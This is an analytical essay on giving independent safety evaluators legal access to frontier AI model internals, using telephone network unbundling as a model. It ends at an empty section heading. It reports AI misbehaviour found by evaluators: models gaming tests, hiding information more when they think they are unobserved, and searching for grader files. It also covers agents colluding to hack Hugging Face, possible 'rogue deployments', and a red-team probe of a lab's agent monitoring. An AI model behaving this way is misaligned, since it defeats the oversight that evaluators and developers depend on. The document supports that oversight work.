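# Mandated access to frontier model internals for independent safety evaluators: lessons from telephone network unbundling

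## Safety evaluators, AI labs and the duty to share telephone networks

An AI safety evaluator is a body that tests a company's AI models or examines its safety practices, and is neither owned nor governed by that company. The companies discussed here are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The lab usually decides how much of a model an evaluator can see.

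Firms that wanted to compete with a local telephone company in the United States once had a similar problem, because that company owned the only local network. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 imposed an access mandate on local telephone companies. An access mandate is a legal duty to let outsiders use or inspect something a firm controls. This one now has thirty years of history. A similar duty on AI labs would raise many of the same questions about who may ask for access, what they may access, what price they pay, and who settles disputes.

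### What evaluators do

Much of a safety evaluator's work is trying to get a model to do something harmful under controlled conditions. An evaluator might tell a model to break into a test computer, or have a biologist check whether its advice would help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three kinds of outside help: independent tests in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the lab's own methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on real tasks from their fields.

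Evaluators also face practical obstacles, such as the price of test material. A tester interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) wanted to test models on serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, his team would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One lab replied that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

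Two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, come up often. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.

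Governments also have evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which started as the AI Safety Institute inside the standards agency NIST and was renamed in 2025. A speaker on Lawfare described such institutes as government-backed scientific offices and counted ten worldwide, of which only the EU's AI Office was also a regulator. An office that is not a regulator has no authority of its own to order a lab to hand anything over.

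Outside evaluators get little access to the labs' systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the labs, found that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. When a lab grants more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the assessment's timing and scope and the publication of the results. In September 2026 several labs promised outside evaluators employee-like access, though they do not yet have a duty to provide it.

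### What "model internals" means

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the lab sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. When a user types a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and runs them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The values it computes along the way are called activations. An engineer can also calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given number changed slightly. The weights, activations and gradients together make up the model's internals, which are hidden from the user, who sees only the answer.

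Suppose an evaluator asks a model to tidy up a company's accounts and gives it an easy chance to hide a loss. The model reports the loss honestly. Judged by its output alone, it passes. But the model may have detected that it was being tested, and a model that behaves well when it detects a test may not behave well otherwise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls this problem evaluation awareness.

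With access to the activations, she can look for signs that the model treated the accounting task as a test. She first records the activations while the model reads a few hundred texts that are obviously tests and a few hundred that are obviously ordinary work, and fits a simple formula that separates the two groups. Then she applies the formula to the accounting task. If it gives a strong "test" reading, the honest report is weaker evidence of the model's honesty than it seemed. She might also weaken that pattern of activations and run the task again to see whether the model still reports the loss. Her formula could be wrong (perhaps it only learned to detect formal language), so the reading is only a clue, but she could not get it from the answer, which would be word for word the same whether or not the model had recognized a test.

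Evaluators may need access to more than a model's internals. Apollo Research points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the lab's own staff may have been using it for months. Much of the risk also depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, told Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power.

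### The parts of a local telephone network

In the telephone network of the 1990s, a pair of copper wires, called the line or "loop", ran from each house to a building owned by the telephone company. A switch in that building connected the caller's line to the line of the person called. Thicker cables called trunks ran between switches. In virtually every area, a single company, the incumbent, owned nearly all of this network, as government lawyers explained to the Supreme Court in the Department of Justice's *FCC v. Iowa Utilities Bd*. An entrant is a rival that needs the incumbent's network to reach customers.

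Another part of each incumbent's network was its ordering system, the software it used to sign up customers and keep track of their service. An entrant that had won a customer sent the order into that system electronically and received confirmations as the incumbent completed each step. Without access to the system, a rival "cannot fill its customers' orders", as Justice Scalia wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004).

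An entrant can serve a household that leaves the incumbent by leasing the existing line instead of laying a new one. The entrant sends an order through the ordering system, and a technician in the incumbent's building moves the wire from the incumbent's switch to the entrant's equipment, which is housed in the same building (an arrangement called collocation). When the household calls a neighbor who has stayed with the incumbent, the call has to cross from the entrant's network to the incumbent's.

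That story involves both of the main legal terms, unbundling and interconnection. Unbundling is the duty to lease separate parts of the network, such as the line, so that an entrant can rent what it lacks and supply the rest itself. Interconnection is the linking of two networks so that customers of one can call customers of the other. Unbundling requires much more of the incumbent. Marius Schwartz, an economist at the Justice Department, noted in a speech defending the government's strictness with the incumbents that interconnection takes relatively modest cooperation, whereas sharing the network itself takes many new technical systems, protocols and business arrangements (Schwartz 1999, *Conditioning the Bells' Entry Into Long Distance*).

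Some rivals built their own long-distance networks, but they still depended on the local company at each end of a call. After the government broke up the national Bell telephone system in 1984, competitors laid their own cables between cities, and average long-distance prices fell by more than 70%. The Department of Justice argued that running new wires to every home and business in a city was economically impracticable even for the largest competitor. In the late 1990s, incumbents still took about 98% of the $100 billion a year that local service and local connections brought in. Without a right to interconnect, a new company could not have built up slowly either, because its first customers could have called only one another.

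Accounts differ on why local telephone service became a monopoly. Lichtman and Picker (2003), in *Entry Policy in Local Telecommunications*, write that one network per town was so expensive that policymakers thought it ridiculous to encourage a second. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 1* (2026), argues that government created the local monopolies on purpose, through licenses, price controls and other rules. The cause made little practical difference to an entrant in 1996, because there was only one finished network and removing the legal barriers would not by itself have produced another.

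### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress responded by requiring incumbents to share their networks. The U.S. Code's section on *Interconnection* (2011) obliges them to interconnect with entrants, lease parts of their networks separately, sell their services wholesale for resale, and make room for entrants' equipment. The incumbent and the entrant must first negotiate in good faith. Between the 135th and the 160th day after the entrant's request, either company may ask the state's utility regulator to arbitrate any open issues, which the regulator must settle within nine months of the request. Prices must be based on the cost of providing access and may include a reasonable profit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, had six months to write the detailed rules and met the deadline in August 1996, after receiving about 17,000 pages of comments.

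The arbitration clause was used in New York, where AT&T wanted to enter the local market but could not agree on terms with the incumbent, Verizon. The open points went to compulsory arbitration, and the state regulator approved the finished agreement in 1997, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted.

Under 47 U.S.C. § 252, the state regulator must open each such agreement to public inspection within ten days of approving it, and any other entrant may claim access on the same terms. An evaluator negotiating with an AI lab today usually has no comparable public agreement to cite.

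The Act also offered the Bell companies, the regional incumbents created by the 1984 breakup, a reward for opening their local networks. They could not sell long-distance service to customers in their home states, but they could win permission by showing the FCC that their networks met a fourteen-point checklist for openness.

### The comparison as an argument

Put as an argument, the case for treating labs like telephone companies goes roughly like this:

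1. One firm controls something that outsiders need and cannot duplicate.
2. The firm gains by withholding it.
3. A public purpose depends on the outsiders having access.
4. So the law must compel access and police its terms.

The argument that outsiders need access because they can't practically build their own substitute looks at least as strong for AI models as for telephone networks. A new telephone company could in principle have used any network that reached the same houses, but an evaluator needs the particular model she is evaluating. Some developers publish their weights, but studying those models may tell her little about another lab's closed model.

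Congress required telephone companies to share their networks to promote competition, which it hoped would lower prices and improve service. The purpose of giving evaluators access to AI models is instead to provide reliable knowledge about whether the models are safe. Brundage and colleagues say users, investors, insurers and policymakers all need this knowledge and cannot get it from the labs' own statements.

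The comparison is weaker on the incentive to withhold access, because an evaluator such as METR does not sell a chatbot or compete with the labs it inspects. When an incumbent telephone company leased a line to a rival, it usually lost the customer on that line, so it had a clear reason to delay. A lab that opens its model to an evaluator loses no customer that way. It does risk an embarrassing finding, a delayed launch or a leaked secret, which may matter more to it than a few lost sales, but a good report from a credible outsider can also help sell its product. OpenAI has worked with outside testers since the launch of GPT-4 and gives trust as one of its reasons. Verizon, by contrast, was compelled to share parts of its network with rivals, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted the considerable expense of doing so.

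A telephone entrant that got bad service lost money, so it had good reason to complain to the regulator. An evaluator that gets poor access may instead stay quiet so that the lab keeps inviting it back, particularly if it relies on the lab for free use of the models. METR acknowledges that labs have given it such use, and Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are many questions about the field's independence.

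The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, since a firm that gains by withholding access might still be persuaded to grant it without a legal command. Brundage and colleagues, who want deep access, rely heavily on insurance and government purchasing rules to make audits worthwhile for labs. The second half of the conclusion, about policing the terms, seems safer to me, because a firm under a bare duty to share could still name an absurd price or take a year to reply. Most of the 1996 Act's mechanisms exist to prevent that.

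Commentators have drawn opposite lessons for AI from the Telecommunications Act of 1996. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026) collects several of them. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act became law, thinks active government served the country well in the 1990s and proposes an Artificial Intelligence Commission modeled partly on the FCC. Mark Jamison, the volume's editor, expects that such an agency would write rules that freeze a fast-changing industry in place, and Thierer largely agrees with him. The disagreement stems from a dispute over whether the Act's sharing rules worked at all. Hundt's commission would have a much wider job than evaluator access, covering privacy, children's safety, lost jobs and competition with China. Jamison's criticism bears more directly on an access mandate because he faults the forced sharing of networks more than any other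 part of the Act and blames it for years of litigation.

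## Levels of access to a model's internals

An evaluator who asks an AI lab for "deeper access" could mean anything from an extra week of testing to a copy of the weights, whereas a telephone entrant could ask for a named part of the network, such as the line to a particular house, and both companies knew what the request covered. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a vocabulary for evaluators' requests. It distinguishes access to the model, information about the model and time to test it, and combines the three into levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

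| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the lab discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box access, minimal information | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning; try earlier versions and a version without safety training; switch safety filters on and off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; brief statements about the lab's own test results; the safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
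| 2. Grey-box access, substantial information | Train the model further on chosen data; change how it selects words; see the probability of each word; see the safety filters' verdicts | How the released model connects to tools and data; its settings; a detailed account of the lab's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| 3. White-box access, comprehensive information | Read and change activations; read gradients; set the objective of further training; test the safety filters on their own | Detailed contents of the training data; full test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

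### What an evaluator can learn at each level

At Level 1, the evaluator reads both the model's final answer and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which labs often hide from ordinary users. According to the IAPS policy brief *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on a test) comes from reading this reasoning.

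With this access, an evaluator can find out whether a model will do something harmful when asked, and whether it can do it once the safety training is removed. A positive result is hard to dispute, but a negative one is much weaker evidence, because the evaluator has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and may not have drawn out the model's full abilities. METR faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. In three weeks, it caught o3 gaming its tests in roughly 1–2% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. But METR warned that it had worked quickly and used only "simple agent scaffolds", basic versions of the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected more effort to produce higher scores, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to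 test* reported. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had even less time, about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

At level 2 the evaluator can also estimate how likely a rare behavior is. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. If she can only sample answers, she needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%. If the lab's interface gives her the probability of each successive word in a text she chooses, she can multiply those probabilities to get the answer's likelihood in seconds. The result covers only that exact wording, so the total probability of the dangerous answer, however it is worded, is higher.

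Fine-tuning, or further training, helps evaluators find out whether a model has an ability it isn't showing. If a model fails a chemistry test and then does well after training on a few hundred worked examples, it probably had most of the chemistry knowledge already.

Level 3 lets the evaluator investigate why the model behaved as it did, and whether it would behave the same way if it interpreted the situation differently. She can fit a probe, like the formula used to look for signs of a test in the accounting task, or steer the model by adding or subtracting a pattern of activations while it runs. Researchers developed these methods largely on models with published weights. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

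The scheme is inconsistent about activations, which would matter in a legal text. Charnock and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box access in their general overview, but leave activations off the list for level 2. A lab that promised "grey-box access" could therefore provide word probabilities but no activations and still claim to have kept its promise. A duty that listed each required item would avoid that argument.

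### The model and the company around it

The levels mostly describe access to a model and to facts about it, but some safety questions are about the lab. One example is whether the monitoring system detects an AI agent misbehaving inside the company, and whether anyone reads the alert. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what an outsider would need to answer such questions: infrastructure such as monitoring systems and training environments, staff to interview and meetings to attend, and documents such as agent logs and incident reports.

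Access to a model and access to the organization that develops it are poor substitutes for each other. An evaluator could read every activation in a model without learning whether its developer monitors it properly. An evaluator who has the whole training dataset but sees only the model's outputs would find it very hard to detect some problems, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior).

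METR combined the two kinds of access in the spring of 2026 for its first Frontier Risk Report. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received nonpublic information, including how the companies used those models themselves. METR concluded that agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It could hardly have judged that from model tests alone, because what an agent could do without being caught depends on where the company lets it work and who monitors it.

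### Why a clean test result may mislead

The main argument for level 3 starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. It also describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same thing inside six models with published weights. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025), in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded the activations for each. Averaging the differences gave them a direction in the space of activations:

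d = average of (activations on the "evaluator" prompt − activations on the "real user" prompt)

They then took new prompts from real conversations and from a benchmark that tests honesty, and scored them by how far each prompt's activations lay along this direction. At the best layer of every model, a random benchmark prompt scored as more test-like than a random real conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

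A test can still be informative when a model recognizes it, as long as recognizing it doesn't make the model behave better. If a trustworthy model passes 99% of the time, and an untrustworthy one that recognizes the test passes 95% of the time, an evaluator learns almost nothing from a pass about whether a model is trustworthy.

Some direct evidence indicates that models do behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning during tests and counted covert actions (roughly, hiding or distorting relevant information). The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in an evaluation, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) concludes from results like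 these that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and always affects black-box results, but one experiment on one model can't support so broad a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside body has already declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

The o3 experiment also needed less than white-box access. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow, but they didn't need access to its activations. Their method works only when the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. The case for reading activations depends on whether models also recognize tests without mentioning them.

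### Reading and suppressing test recognition in Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos Preview internally represented its situation as a test, and published the results in the model's system card, a technical safety report. It ran the model through a large set of automated scenarios and discarded those that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. In the rest, it took the activations at the marker that opens the model's turn, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. A tool called an activation verbalizer turned those activations into short English descriptions, and a grader checked whether the descriptions mentioned a test.

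The grader found no sign of evaluation awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 83.0% of the model's turns, while 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. Apollo Research gives the split as 6.5% unspoken and 0.8% spoken, so an evaluator who read only the model's text would have missed most of the cases. As a check, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns of real coding work by its own staff and found unspoken awareness in seven of them (about 0.3%) and spoken awareness in none. Anthropic cautions that real situations with higher stakes might cause more false alarms.

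In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation. It wrote nothing that treated the request as a test, but the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation.

Anthropic then tried suppressing the recognition to see what the model would do. It built three directions by the method of paired prompts, one for recognizing a test, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when watched. While the model worked through the scenarios, the researchers subtracted a small amount of one direction from its activations:

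new activations = old activations − 0.1 × d

The steering direction d is scaled so that at full strength it would be about as large as the model's typical activations in its middle layer. For comparison, the experiment also used directions unrelated to safety, built from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

With the test-related directions suppressed, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users do harm. Deception rose slightly, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

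These results are fairly reassuring about Mythos Preview, although Anthropic steered an early version rather than the finished one. They also support giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator limited to outputs would have recorded the better behavior but could not have told how much of it depended on the model's reading of the situation. Only Anthropic's own employees could run the experiment. Apollo Research wants labs that use such steering in their own tests to offer outside evaluators an equivalent. The need remains with newer models, since Anthropic reported that awareness was still significant in the later Mythos 5 and that the model did not always put it into words.

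### How far to trust the readings

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a young field, and its methods often give conflicting results. Heidari and colleagues compared their internal score with the models' written responses to 1,000 prompts. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal score and the written signs did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer, which was about what a random direction achieved in most of the models.

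One explanation is that models often recognize a test without mentioning it in their output, which is the case where white-box access would help most. Another possibility is that the score partly measures style, since benchmark questions and real conversations differ in style and a direction that separates them might be tracking that difference. Anthropic had similar trouble with a probe it built as a second way of detecting awareness in Mythos Preview. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic put more trust in transcripts that both methods flagged, including the one from the uranium scenario.

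Steering can also break a model if it changes the activations too much. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues steered, Qwen3-32B, returned empty responses at some settings. Anthropic kept its steering strength at 0.1 because larger values began to produce strange outputs. So when a steered model misbehaves, an evaluator has to show that suppressing the idea caused the misbehavior, rather than general damage to the model.

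The usual check on a steering result is to steer with a random direction and see whether the same thing happens. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how auditors should interpret steering, finds this too weak. A stricter check rebuilds the direction after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of prompts, but even the scrambled version can retain much of the original direction. The study recommends comparing directions at steering strengths that disturb the model's outputs equally, and breaking "steering worked" into claims that an auditor can test one at a time. Anthropic's control directions, derived from sentences about trains, were better than random noise because the researchers built them the same way as the test-related directions. But they don't show what the test-related directions contain. A model's representation of "this looks like a test" may overlap with its representation of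 "this request looks suspicious", and suppressing the second would make any model more likely to help with misuse, which is where Anthropic saw the largest effect.

Evaluators also need skill and time to turn activations into findings. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to study it. Apollo Research concedes that labs understand their own training runs better than outsiders could, but argues that evaluators can specialize in detecting scheming and spread the cost over several labs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a lab's internal safety work but cannot replace it.

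These are good reasons not to treat white-box results as conclusive, but weaker reasons to refuse access. Labs already publish safety claims based on such results, and outsiders who can't rerun the experiments can't tell whether a lab's probe measured style or its steering only damaged the model.

### The first two embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work with employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR ran the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside the company, to see what it would miss.

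Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments that the exercise found several previously unnoticed vulnerabilities. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing the model from outside would very likely have missed it, so this is good evidence that access to the organization changes what evaluators find. However, the exercise was small, with one person examining part of one lab's monitoring.

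The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, went to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all between late July and mid-August.

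METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access in unusual detail. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. The two sides agreed to investigate seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested, and left out the question of whether the company's safeguards had worked.

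METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After getting a much broader set on the third visit, they substantially revised their report. For instance, they discovered that a term they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent.

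METR could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun a situation with one detail changed or look at the model's activations. It therefore had less than level 1 access to the model, despite remarkable access to the company's records. The agreed questions did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and METR could not have tested that without the model.

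The three investigators couldn't read all the material in six days, so they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents analyze it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the agents making mistakes and said it couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled it.

OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published report except the basic scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private version. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day. METR had not seen that account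 beforehand and had no mandate to check it.

METR's investigators acknowledged that, while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They stood by their conclusions but said this had influenced some of their judgment calls about wording and redactions.

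## Pledges, audit laws and regulators' powers to demand access

METR could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it in. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had no legal way to insist, because an evaluator under contract has only the rights the lab agreed to give it. Lawmakers can require labs to hire auditors and give those auditors a right to see whatever the job requires, or they can let a regulator demand access and send in experts it chooses. A bill in the US Congress would require labs to hire such auditors. In the European Union, the regulator has had the power to demand access since 2 August 2026. Most of what outsiders now see inside the labs still comes from contracts, several of them only weeks old.

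### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the main passage. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whether or not other labs followed.

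Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon similarly promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Labs also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, since a lab could fulfill it by giving an evaluator a week of black-box testing. The difference mattered when OpenAI announced its program.

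### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only within categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance. This limit is weaker protection for METR because Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories.

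The terms can also vary between projects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material.

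Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison fits the working arrangements, such as desks and laptops, better than it fits the authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company gave each of four organizations a separate subject. The four include Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability.

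| Assessor | What it examines | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records |
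| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Problems in training runs | Model internals, analyzed with Goodfire's own software |

Goodfire is the only one of the four assessors whose announced task is to analyze model internals. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If so, the assessor with the deepest technical access in the program has the least public role.

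The other agreements come closer to outside scrutiny. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

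Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what it received. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce can therefore appeal, but the committee is part of the organization under assessment.

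Critics complained within days that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list, and must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

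The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Transluce, which had good reason to be polite about its new partner, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, which it plausibly does, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also welcomes the program, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it. But Apollo and Transluce have no way to hold Altman to the larger promise except by complaining or leaving.

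### A compulsory auditor: the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would turn some of these negotiated terms into legal duties. The text dates from July 2026, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach at state level, with the lab hiring the outside auditor.

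The federal bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company's duties depend on its size over the previous 36 months.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual audit | Annual audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

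The annual audit checks whether the lab follows its own published safety framework, so a lab with a weak framework could pass by following it. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the lab's practices are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

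A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, which the bill calls "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary must revoke an organization's license if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organization had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This is a sensible way to deter evaluators from staying quiet to keep a lab's goodwill. It doesn't remove the temptation entirely, since the lab still picks its verifier and may prefer an undemanding one.

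Once a verifier is hired, the lab must give it timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The lab may impose security and confidentiality rules if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

This clause names staff and records but not weights, activations or gradients. A verifier who wanted to repeat Anthropic's steering experiment would have to argue that changing activations was reasonably necessary, and the lab could answer that transcripts were enough. The Under Secretary could settle the matter in advance by writing minimum requirements for assessments. Otherwise, the verifier could refer the refusal to the Attorney General, who could sue for an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation. The bill's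 section on verification has no equivalent of the Telecommunications Act's arbitration timetable, and a lawsuit could easily outlast a reporting period.

The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, so the lab cannot edit the government's copy first. Each report must describe any material limit on scope, access or information, which Apollo and METR had to negotiate for the right to disclose. This requirement may be the most useful part of the access rules because it works without a lawsuit. For example, if a lab refuses to let the verifier interview its engineers, the Under Secretary will learn of it from a report within months.

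The lab then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether the fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can get the full report on request.

The first compulsory assessment might start 18 months or more after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest labs would have a year to comply once the first verifier with room for a client was licensed.

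### The EU's power to demand access

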